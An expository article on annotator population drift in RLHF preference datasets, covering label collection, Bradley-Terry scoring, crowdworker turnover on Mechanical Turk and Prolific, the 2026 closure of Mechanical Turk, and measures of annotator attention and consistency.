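# Annotator population drift and its effects on human preference datasets

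## What preference datasets are and how their annotators can change

A preference dataset is a collection of human choices between AI-written responses. Each entry holds a prompt, two responses, and a preference label that records which response somebody judged better. AI developers use these datasets to train and compare language models. Annotators are the crowdworkers, contractors or experts who judge the responses, for pay or by invitation. A project's pool is the set of people it draws its annotators from at a given time.

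Annotator population drift (drift for short) is a change over time in who is in the annotator pool or in how its members work. Members leave and new ones join, and those who stay may start to read less carefully or use a chatbot to help them choose. A dataset collected over a year may therefore hold the choices of several rather different groups, stored as if one group had made them all.

### From a prompt to a stored label

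The process begins with a prompt, which may come from a user of an existing product or from an annotator. A language model produces two or more responses, and an annotator picks between them. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on training with human feedback, using a prompt for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, the tendency of air molecules to scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other attributes it to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". If an annotator picks the Rayleigh answer, the resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

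Projects differ in how they ask for the choice. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every step, using an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. As Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, the developers then reduced that scale to a record of which reply won, so "much better" and "barely better" became the same label. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI showed contractors four to nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

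A preference label is always relative to the alternatives the annotator saw. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, with the chosen one only less wrong than the other.

Labels usually arrive in waves, and a large dataset consists of many waves collected in sequence. Each wave is a batch that one pool of annotators produces in one period under one set of instructions. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early weeks are used for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the data from those weeks.

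### What developers do with the labels

Preference datasets are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's outputs. Second, where several people have judged the same output, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority. Third, they train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on ranked pairs of responses, but they depend on the annotators just as much.

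Developers also use this kind of label to evaluate models. Annotators compare responses from two models, and the developers count how often each model wins. Bai and colleagues turned their crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. This kind of evaluation has since become an industry. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that the company behind Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

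The same team of annotators can supply the training comparisons and carry out the main evaluations, as about 40 contractors did for InstructGPT. A change in such a team can affect both the model and the evaluation results its developers use to judge it.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

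P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.386 points more than B. Since e^1.386 is about 4, the odds that an annotator prefers A are four to one, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80%. Equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 3.386 and 2 give the same prediction as 1.386 and 0.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from labels. For every stored label, the training program computes the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, takes the negative logarithm as the loss, and adjusts the scores to make the average loss small. If 80 of 100 annotators chose A, the loss on that pair is smallest when the difference in scores is about 1.386. This difference depends on the annotators as well as the responses. If another 100 annotators compared the same two responses and only 60 chose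 A, the best-fitting difference for their labels would be about 0.405.

The usual interpretation of preference data ignores changes in the annotator pool. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which develops a hypothesis but does not yet test it, spells out the assumption behind it: for any prompt, there is one stable probability that people prefer one response to the other, and each label is a noisy sample of it. Under this assumption, disagreement is noise that averages out with enough labels. But if the pool changes, there is no single probability to estimate, and a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of a blend of pools.

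### Four forms of drift

An annotator population changes most obviously when people join or leave it. A vendor may open an office in another country, or a platform may lose its most active workers to a competitor. Even if everyone in the new pool is diligent, the labels will change if the newcomers have different preferences about length, tone or caution.

Annotators' attention can change even when the group stays the same. Someone who read both responses to the end in the first week may be skimming by the tenth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the less familiar possibility that long exposure to distressing material changes what annotators reward, perhaps making them favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They state that direct evidence for this in preference labelling is still missing.

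Annotators' expertise changes when a project replaces general crowdworkers with nurses or programmers, or when annotators learn on the job. Expertise matters most when a response is fluent but wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for such answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends expert labels as one remedy.

Finally, annotators may begin to use AI, either without telling the project (undisclosed AI use) or because the project shows them an AI's suggestion or critique (AI-assisted annotation). In both cases, the label no longer records an unaided human choice, even if the annotators and their skills haven't changed.

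These forms of drift overlap in practice. Replacing crowdworkers with doctors changes both the membership and the expertise of the annotator pool. A tired annotator also has more reason to use a chatbot to do the work.

The literature has no settled terms for these changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses "annotator drift" for labels that change over time for any reason. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) uses "preference drift" and models it with a Bradley-Terry score that depends on the date as well as on the prompt and response. Lambert says that preferences "drift during and after labeling", which can happen within one person. These terms mostly describe a change in the labels or in the preferences behind them, and annotator population drift is one possible cause of that change.

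Whether drift does any harm depends on what the annotators are for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Ouyang and colleagues leaned this way when they selected contractors partly by how often these contractors agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. A new pool is then harmless if it matches the designers equally well. Annotators may instead supply evidence about facts, in which case a move towards experts is an improvement. Or they may have some authority over the model's behaviour because they represent the public. In that case, replacing a broad sample of people with forty specialists removes the reason to heed the annotators, however good the specialists are.

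### Other changes that arrive at the same moment

Labels can also shift from one wave to the next when the pool has not changed at all.

New prompts are the most obvious cause. Annotators who prefer brief answers to trivia questions may well not prefer brevity when the prompt asks for a short story. Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT with prompts written by their contractors, but later most prompts came from customers. The reward model's training set ended up with 6,623 prompts from contractors and 26,584 from customers.

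The responses also change, by design. Developers try to collect labels on the output of the model they are currently training, because labels on another model's output are less useful for training it. Bai and colleagues gathered their data in three stages. The first used responses from their initial models, the second used responses that an early preference model had picked as the best of several, and the third used responses from models retrained about once a week. Annotators who joined late were therefore choosing between better answers than those who joined early.

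The instructions annotators follow can also change. Those for InstructGPT "evolved over the course of the project". Contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, then reversed that order in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore give opposite labels to the same pair of responses while following the instructions both times.

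The hardest case is a real change in what the public wants. People who have used chatbots for several years may have tired of a manner they once found charming, and annotators, as members of the public, would change their ratings too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with a version of this problem in which people's answers vary from session to session. If their preferences really have changed, a model trained on the earlier answers will make more errors over time.

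Statistical work on changing data helps to partly sort these causes. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) treats such problems as a shift in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. In preference data, X is a comparison (the prompt and its two responses) and Y is the label. The joint distribution factors into P(X), which comparisons people see, and P(Y|X), how they label a given comparison. New prompts and stronger models change P(X), while drift, rewritten instructions and a change in public taste all change P(Y|X). A project can separate these two groups of causes by having annotators relabel some old comparisons, called anchor items, unchanged in each wave, but this does not separate drift from the effects of instructions and public taste.

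### Two waves, five explanations

Suppose a lab collects 1,000 comparisons in January and another 1,000 in July, each between a long response and a short one. Annotators choose the long response 600 times in January and 700 times in July. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the advantage of the long response has grown from 0.405 to 0.847. Chance is a poor explanation, since the standard error on the ten-point difference is only about two points. Something has changed, and any of these would do:

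| Possible cause | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| The pool | A third of annotators skim | Two thirds skim |
| The prompts | Half ask for advice | Three quarters ask for advice |
| The responses | Long responses repeat themselves | Long responses add useful detail |
| The instructions | Guidelines favour brevity | Guidelines do not mention length |
| Public taste | Six people in ten like a fuller answer | Seven in ten do |

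Either change could explain the rise from 60% to 70%. If skimmers pick the longer response 80% of the time and careful readers pick it 50% of the time, the change in the annotator pool produces exactly those figures. If long responses win 80% of the time on requests for advice and 40% on everything else, the change in prompts produces them too.

The lab's best response depends on which row is true. If more of the annotators are skimming, the January labels are better. If the public has changed its mind, the January labels are out of date, and discarding the July labels would be a mistake. If the long responses got better, both waves of labels are right and nothing needs fixing.

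Collecting 100,000 labels in each wave would make the 60% and 70% estimates more precise, but it would not rule out any of the five explanations. Agreement between annotators is not much help either, because skimmers who all choose the longer answer will largely agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise note that quality control based on agreement does not remove any bias that annotators share. To argue that the annotators have changed, an analyst has to hold the other causes fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list prompt topic, model version and changes to the guidelines as things to control for.

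### Why drift usually stays out of sight

Those controls need information that many preference datasets lack, partly because the standard reward-model loss uses only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. An engineer who merges a dozen waves of labels into one file can therefore drop the annotators' names and the dates without affecting training. The method in *Right Now, Wrong Then* also requires the time of each label.

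According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF datasets open to analysis often include timestamps, but they don't reliably include annotator identifiers and usually lack records of workload and breaks. Timestamps can show that the labels changed in July, for example, but not whether the same people were working in January.

Some annotator identities are missing to protect privacy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries, whose creators wanted data that nobody could trace to an individual. Giving each annotator a random code can provide much of this anonymity while keeping each person's labels linked, but someone has to create the codes and keep them when merging the files.

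Commercial secrecy explains much of the rest. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Vendor contracts often forbid releasing the data by default, and labs normally don't publish their labelling instructions. The vendor also manages the workforce, so the lab may not know if half its annotators are new in a given month.

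Academic papers disclose more, but not everything relevant to annotator drift. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing in general, so its figures are only indirect evidence about preference datasets. The papers stated how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, described annotator training for 18.7%, and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Studies that used annotators to evaluate models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. Even when a paper names its crowdsourcing platform, readers may have no way to tell whether the annotators changed during the project.

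## How the membership of annotator pools turns over

Most measurements of turnover come from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace launched in 2005 where customers, called requesters, post small paid tasks such as labelling an image or answering a survey, and workers choose which to do. Social scientists recruited so many participants there that several groups began to study the workforce itself. They used surveys and experiments to find out who was available for online work and how long they stayed, but their data include no preference labels.

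### Estimating the size of a pool

Amazon advertised more than 500,000 registered workers but did not publish how many were active. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimated the number by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches five fish in a pond, tags them and puts them back. The next day she catches four, and one has a tag. If the second catch is a fair sample, a quarter of the fish in the pond have tags. Five fish have tags, so the pond holds about 20. In general,

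N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both.

Each MTurk worker has a permanent ID, so the size of the worker population can be estimated by capture-recapture. In the spring of 2015, two large surveys ran on the platform at the same time. One reached 9,950 workers, the other reached 3,014, and 1,839 people took both. Multiplying the two survey sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated population of about 16,300.

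This estimate assumes that nobody joins or leaves between samples and that everybody is equally likely to be sampled. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) showed in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* that neither assumption holds on MTurk over longer periods. They posted a 30-second demographic survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017, paid five cents for it, and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers. When they applied the simple formula to pairs of months, the estimated population grew as the months lay further apart. This happened because workers from the first month had been leaving, not because the platform was growing. The formula gives a higher estimate when fewer workers from the first month appear in the second.

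To correct for departures, Difallah and colleagues multiplied the estimate by S(t) = e^(−λt), the probability that a worker is still on the platform t days after answering. They compared many pairs of samples at different intervals to estimate the departure rate λ together with the population size.

### How quickly workers leave

Stewart and colleagues applied a similar model to records from seven laboratories in the US, Europe and Australia, covering 114,460 sessions by 33,408 workers between January 2012 and March 2015. In any quarter, the average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers. About 74% of them were still in the pool the next quarter, and about 1,900 newcomers replaced the rest. At that rate, half the pool leaves in about seven months.

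Difallah and colleagues found slower turnover, with half the workers leaving in 404 days. After a year, about 30% of workers would remain by the first estimate and 53% by the second. One possible reason for the gap is that the studies defined leaving differently. A worker who lost interest in psychology experiments would have left the laboratories' pool but might still have answered a five-cent survey.

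At these rates, if a lab collected preference data from such a pool in January and again in July, between 27% and 45% of the January workers would have left by the second wave. The lab might not notice, because the size of the pool hardly changes. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) examines the records of TurkPrime, a service that helps researchers run studies on MTurk. Between 80,000 and 85,000 US workers took tasks through it each year from 2016 to 2018, and more than half of them were new each year.

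The second assumption, that all workers are equally likely to be caught, causes a larger error. Very active workers tend to appear in both catches, which inflates the overlap and makes the population look too small. Difallah and colleagues showed that the overlap grows by a factor of 1 + Var(a)/E(a)², where a is a worker's propensity to take part and E(a) and Var(a) are its mean and variance across workers. If propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this factor is 1.33, and the simple formula gives only three quarters of the true population. Propensities on MTurk were far more skewed. After allowing for this, Difallah and colleagues estimated that about 178,800 people had been available at some point in the 28 months, but only about 2,450 at any one moment.

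Difallah and colleagues therefore called the figure of 7,300 a severe underestimate. Stewart and colleagues had tried to account for differences in worker activity by leaving out the most frequent participants, which barely changed their result. Difallah and colleagues replied that this does not work because the remaining workers still differ in how active they are. Robinson and colleagues counted 250,810 workers who had completed at least one task through TurkPrime alone, which supports the larger figure.

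The small number is still useful to label buyers because it reflects the workers who in practice take one customer's tasks. It also depends on batch size. Stewart and colleagues found that their smallest batches drew on a population of about 3,400 workers and their largest on about 11,400, probably because the most active workers take new tasks first and fill small batches. Higher pay did not increase the number of workers reached. A customer who moves from small batches to large ones may therefore change annotators without meaning to.

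### A small core does most of the work

Headcounts give a poor idea of who produces a dataset. Robinson and colleagues found that the most active 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of all tasks, while the 72.4% with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks did only 12.3%. In an average year, fewer than 5,000 people made up close to half of the participants in US studies on the platform.

The share of annotators who are replaced can be very different from the share of labels that come from new annotators. Suppose a core of 5.7% of a project's annotators produces 42% of its labels. If the core stays and everyone else is replaced, 94% of the annotators are new, but 42% of the labels still come from the same people. If only the core is replaced, few of the annotators are new, but they produce 42% of the labels. In a team of 40 contractors, like the one that labelled data for InstructGPT, a core of that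 proportion would be about two people.

Many of the MTurk workers who came and went within a year did very little work, so the high turnover there is somewhat less alarming than it first appears. But a project can have excellent retention and still drift badly if two or three prolific annotators leave for other jobs.

### Hours, weekdays and seasons

Even when no one joins or leaves a pool, the people working change over the day. Difallah and colleagues found that Americans made up about 45% of MTurk workers at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight UTC, as people in India went to sleep and people in the US came home from work. A requester who did not restrict tasks by country could collect two quite different samples on the same date.

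The differences are smaller for most other traits. Casey, Chandler and colleagues (2017), in *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers*, found "small but important variations" in demographics by time of day, and hardly any by day of the week. They also found that workers who took a task soon after it opened differed from those who came later, so a batch stopped halfway is not a random half of the full batch.

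In *Turking overtime*, Arechar, Kraft-Todd and Rand (2017) tested whether such differences affect what people choose. They recruited 2,336 workers at different times to make decisions about generosity, punishment and patience with real money at stake. Workers at night were less conscientious and more neurotic on a personality survey, and those at weekends were less reflective. Both groups had less experience of online studies. Yet the decisions did not differ by time or day. Economic games are very different from comparing chatbot answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a different group of workers will make different choices.

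There is even less evidence on seasonal effects. *Many Labs 3* followed 2,696 people in 20 university participant pools through an academic semester and found that the time of semester had weak effects on data quality, the proportion of men and women, and a few traits such as stress. Students have exams and holidays at the same time, but crowdworkers in different countries do not, so seasonal effects on an annotator pool could be weaker or different.

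### Platform rules and project filters

A platform can change its workforce by changing a payment option. MTurk's early workers were mostly Americans on moderate incomes. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) described a shift towards an international workforce with many young, well-educated Indians. By then, Amazon had begun to let workers in India take their pay in rupees, which made the work more attractive there.

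Amazon restricted the enrolment of international workers in 2012 and appears to have reversed this policy in 2016. Around May of that year, Difallah and colleagues saw the American share of the workforce drop sharply while the shares of Canada, Britain and other countries rose. The change then slowly faded. A project that compared its labels from April and June 2016 would have sampled the pool near the peak of this shift, but it might have missed the shift if it had compared April 2016 with July 2017 instead.

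Platforms also remove people. Kauffman (2026), a longtime MTurk worker and organiser, describes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* how faulty algorithms suspended accounts, and reports bans on workers who shared an internet address with someone in their household. Such removals have little to do with the quality of a person's labels.

Requesters' filters also change the membership of an individual project's pool. Many researchers admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. According to Robinson and colleagues, the 100-task minimum alone excluded close to 35% of workers, nearly all of them recent arrivals or occasional participants. If a project adds this filter halfway through, its pool immediately becomes more experienced. The filter also delays the effect of new recruitment, because newcomers must first complete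 100 tasks for other requesters.

### Sudden recruitment

During the pandemic, many people looked for online work at once. Arechar and Rand (2021), in *Turking in the time of COVID*, analysed 15,539 responses to 23 of their group's studies between February and July 2020. New accounts made up 17% of participants in a typical study before the US introduced social distancing in March, and 34% afterwards.

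Compared with established workers, the newcomers were younger, more often male, less often white and more favourable to the Republican party. They also did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The newcomers made the pool more representative of the country in some respects, since MTurk had long had too many Democrats, but they were also less attentive.

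Arechar and Rand had opened their studies to inexperienced US workers on 24 February, three weeks before the lockdown. This let them see the influx, but it also raised the share of new people for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. They therefore separated people who arrived between the two dates from those who arrived later, and the later group still differed in ethnicity and puzzle scores. An earlier study of nearly all MTurk workers had found no demographic change. Arechar and Rand suggest the two results are compatible, because many requesters' filters would have kept the newcomers out. Two projects on the same platform in the same month could therefore have had quite different amounts of drift.

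A shorter episode took place in the summer of 2021 on Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants and now also recruits people to train AI models. A teenager named Sarah Frank posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific surveys as a way to earn extra money, and it drew about four million views. *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021), the company's own account, reports around 30,000 resulting sign-ups, heavily skewed towards women in their twenties.

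Researchers who had not set quotas for sex or age suddenly received very lopsided samples, and one found that 91% of participants were women. According to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), the surge disrupted about a third of the studies then active, though Prolific's chief technology officer expected most to be salvageable. Prolific refunded the researchers it judged worst affected and introduced new demographic screening tools.

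The researchers noticed the change because surveys usually ask for sex and age. A preference-labelling project that stored only a prompt and two responses would have had no demographic data to reveal it. Its pool could have become quite different within a week, even if all its annotators were diligent and its instructions stayed the same.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers on 30 July 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reported that it did the same that day for two related services: SageMaker Ground Truth, which companies use to build labelled training sets, and Amazon Augmented AI, which sends a model's output to people for review. Less than four weeks later, Amazon gave notice that MTurk would "permanently close" on 30 September. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reported no explanation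 from Amazon beyond an unspecified assessment.

The September closure also covered MTurk workers hired through Ground Truth and Augmented AI, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). It did not cover everything those services do. Ground Truth customers can also use a vendor's staff or their own (AWS, *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*), and in July Amazon had told existing customers they could carry on as normal. These accounts of the shutdown all date from before 30 September, so they cannot confirm that Amazon carried it out as planned.

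Closing MTurk means that nobody can repeat a labelling job on the pool that first did it. Suppose a company collected preference labels there in 2023 and now finds that a new group of annotators disagrees with them. With the platform closed, the company can't send some of the old comparisons back to see whether MTurk workers still give the same answers. Some of those workers may have joined Prolific or a firm that sells expert annotation, but they will have new accounts there and work alongside different annotators.

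An exact repeat was already impossible. Half the workers left every 404 days, so a requester who returned after two years would have found only about 29% of the original ones, in a pool whose data quality had also declined. That is still enough for a useful comparison if the requester kept the worker IDs, which are in the results files that requesters download. Stewart and colleagues used these IDs to follow workers from one laboratory to another. Under Amazon's timetable, customers can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027. After that, a project that has not saved its own files may be unable to find out how many people made its labels, and how many of them took part in more than one wave.

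### Whether demographic change alters preference labels

This turnover changes the mix of ages, sexes and nationalities in a pool. The change in mix affects a preference dataset only if those groups prefer different answers, and the evidence on whether they do seems at first to conflict.

The most direct evidence of group differences comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the competing replies. The ranking of the models depended partly on whose scores the researchers counted. However, participants chose their own topics, and different groups tended to choose different ones, so some of the apparent disagreement about answers may come from differences in topic.

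*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem. In one part of the study, more than 100 American raters all judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. They were asked whether the chatbot's replies were safe, rather than which of two replies was better. Their answers still varied between demographic groups.

Two other studies suggest that demographics matter very little. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that annotators' demographic, social and attitudinal traits explained less than 10% of the variation in labels in existing datasets of subjective judgments about text. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained to predict how individual annotators would rate toxic comments did not improve significantly when given the annotators' demographic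 groups.

Both sets of findings can be true, because a trait that barely predicts an individual's choices can still shift a pool's average. Suppose a pool has two groups of equal size, and 55% of the first group and 45% of the second prefer the longer of two responses. If a vote for the longer response counts as 1 and a vote for the shorter one as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.0025, or 1% of the total. Someone who knew an annotator's group could guess the label correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the longer response's win rate would be ten percentage points lower in a pool drawn only from the second group than in one drawn only from the first.

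A 30-point gap, with the groups at 65% and 35%, is a very large disagreement. It would explain 9% of the variation, which is still below Hu and Collier's ceiling.

Turnover shifts the average label by the change in a group's share of the labels multiplied by the gap between that group's average label and everyone else's. The table applies this formula to the episodes above. The gaps are assumptions, since none of these four studies compared a pool's labels before and after its membership changed. The Prolific row also assumes that half the participants would normally have been women.

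| Change in the pool | Change in share | Shift in win rate, 10-point gap | Shift in win rate, 30-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts in the 2020 studies, 17% to 34% | 17 points | 1.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Women in one Prolific study, 50% to 91% | 41 points | 4.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Americans on MTurk within a day, 45% to 90% | 45 points | 4.5 points | 13.5 points |
| One group entirely replaces another | 100 points | 10 points | 30 points |

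With 1,000 labels in each wave, chance alone produces differences of about two points, so a project would probably not notice the smallest shift in the table but would almost certainly notice the largest.

Ordinary turnover is unlikely to change the average label much through demographics alone, because newcomers tend to resemble the people they replace in most respects and demographic groups agree on many comparisons. The risk is greater when a platform closes or a project moves to another country, because a group's share of the pool can then change by more than 50 percentage points at once. The risk also varies by subject. Young women and older men probably pick the same answer when only one response gives the correct boiling point of water, but they may well differ over advice on whether to leave a marriage. Averaging the two kinds of question together can hide that disagreement.

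## How attention and consistency vary within and between pools

A pool's labels can change even when its mix of ages, sexes and nationalities stays the same, because its members start to read less carefully or contradict themselves more often. Most evidence of such changes comes from surveys on MTurk, and some comes from image labelling and people's ratings of chatbot answers. Of these, the ratings are most similar to preference labels.

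### Ways to detect careless answers

Projects most often rely on attention checks, which are questions with known answers placed among the real ones. A survey may ask for the name of a company mentioned a few lines earlier, and a preference-labelling project may include a pair in which one response is gibberish. Someone who clicks at random will fail about half of the gibberish pairs, but someone who recognises the checks can pass them all and skim everything else. MTurk workers used their forums to warn each other about checks. *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues, 2023) reports that YouTube videos also taught workers how to spot them.

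Researchers can instead look for implausible answers. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, avoided the best-known type of attention check because professional survey-takers recognise it. They asked 576 MTurk workers for their year of birth near the start of a survey and their age near the end. They also asked where people lived, and later had them pick that place from a list that included the ten least populated cities in the US. They then asked for a short description of the survey's main task, and counted an answer such as "NICE" as a failure. In all, 6.8% of respondents failed at least one of five measures of this kind. The measures correlated only moderately (0.32 on average), so a project that uses just one will miss people whom another would catch.

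Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Marshall and colleagues flagged surveys completed in less than six and a half minutes but did not discard any for speed alone, since some careful workers are fast and some read a task before formally accepting it. Slow responses are not necessarily careful either, since some workers held on to surveys for extra time so that requesters would not reject their work. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, people who hid their location spent 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, probably because they were looking up the answers, while ordinary respondents spent 30 seconds.

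Repeated questions test whether people agree with themselves. Suppose an annotator has a firm preference on every comparison, but reads only a fraction a of them and guesses on the rest. If she reads a repeated comparison both times, her two labels will match. Otherwise they match half the time, so

P(match) = a² + (1 − a²)/2 = (1 + a²)/2

An annotator who reads 80% of the comparisons and guesses on the rest will match her own earlier answers 82% of the time, and one who reads half of them will do so 62.5% of the time. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 20 repeats, the standard error on an 82% match rate is almost nine percentage points, so 20 repeats are enough to identify someone who guesses constantly but not to rank diligent annotators.

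Repeated comparisons also fail to detect careless habits that are consistent. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will choose the same response every time, unless the project swaps the order, which makes her choose the other one. An annotator who always picks the longer response will be consistent whether or not the order is swapped.

### The decline in survey quality on MTurk

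In the summer of 2018, researchers began to complain of nonsensical answers from MTurk. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020), in *An MTurk Crisis?*, compared four waves of data collected before, during and after that summer. More participants failed the validity checks, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and some well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out suspect responses reduced these problems.

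Kennedy and colleagues traced much of the problem to ineligible respondents. They examined the IP addresses of 24,930 respondents to 38 US-only surveys conducted over five years. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents either had foreign addresses or were using a virtual private server, a rented computer that can hide a person's location. The share had already exceeded 15% in April 2015, so the problem began before the 2018 spike.

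In a survey of 576 workers, respondents on private servers and other foreign respondents gave much worse data than ordinary respondents. Only 2.8% of ordinary respondents failed a quality measure, compared with 23.9% of those on private servers and 32.0% of the other foreign respondents, although the last group had just 25 people. Party allegiance and political ideology correlated at 0.86 among ordinary respondents and about 0.45 in the other two groups. Much of the apparent fall in attention was therefore a change in who was in the pool, which the platform's own location filter had failed to prevent.

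Marshall and colleagues ran nearly the same survey on MTurk four times, each time restricting it to US workers with a 95% approval rate. The survey included 25 statements about social media that people rated from 1 to 7. The last column of the table gives the gap between the highest and lowest average rating after the researchers removed unusable responses.

| Date | Responses | Unusable | Share unusable | Gap between average ratings |
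|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 4.23 |
| April 2018 | 500 | 26 | 5.2% | 3.74 |
| February 2019 | 500 | 62 | 12.4% | 3.51 |
| June 2022 | 250 | 222 | 88.8% | 3.04 |

Before cleaning, the 2022 averages all lay between 4.54 and 5.18. Workers seemed mildly in favour of every statement, including ones that earlier groups had rejected.

Marshall and colleagues blame poor English more than bad faith. When asked to describe the last time they removed something from a social network, almost 10% of the 2022 respondents gave an answer such as "11:00 PM". When asked where two characters in the survey, Greg and Homer, worked, at least 17 people gave answers connected with *The Simpsons*, apparently after searching the web. These workers were making an effort, but an annotator who struggles with a one-line question in English would be a poor judge of two long English responses.

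Attention checks would not have been enough to clean the 2022 data. Of the 222 unusable responses, 69 passed both checks, as did 26 of the 28 good ones. Keeping every response that passed would have left 95, nearly three quarters of them unusable.

The 88.8% figure comes from one batch that workers completed in about two hours on a Monday afternoon, so it should not be taken as an estimate for the whole platform. Fewer than 222 people may have been behind the bad responses. Five accounts, for example, completed the sentence "Susie is looking for a job as a" with "women", which suggests that workers were collaborating or that one person controlled several accounts. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, criticise readers for generalising from a similarly extreme result in a mental-health study on MTurk, which classed only 14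 of its 529 respondents as human. But the four surveys show a decline that began well before 2022, and Kennedy and colleagues found the same trend by a different method.

### Differences between platforms

Some of the clearest evidence that quality differs between platforms comes from pairs of contradictory statements. People who agree that they talk a lot should disagree that they rarely talk, so answers to the two statements should correlate negatively. The correlation turns positive if some participants agree with everything and others disagree with everything. In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave 27 such pairs to 100 people on Prolific, 100 on Connect and two MTurk samples of 400 and 600. Most pairs correlated negatively on Prolific and Connect, while over 96% correlated positively on MTurk. In an earlier sample of 562 MTurk workers, "I do not sleep well"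 and "I sleep soundly" had a correlation of 0.54.

Neither common attention checks nor recruiting only workers with good reputations and long records fixed the problem. Chmielewski and Kucker had found screening useful a few years earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that the checks became much less effective as workers learned to recognise them. If so, a project's pass rate could stay at 95% for years while its annotators read less and less.

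More intensive screening seems to have worked better. CloudResearch (formerly TurkPrime) assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers, approved about 100,000 and blocked about 65,000, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues gave identical questionnaires to three MTurk samples, one before this vetting began, one shortly afterwards and one almost a year later. The questionnaires were more reliable and more valid after vetting began. A customer who switched to the approved group partway through a project would have improved the data, but would also have excluded 39% of the assessed workers at once.

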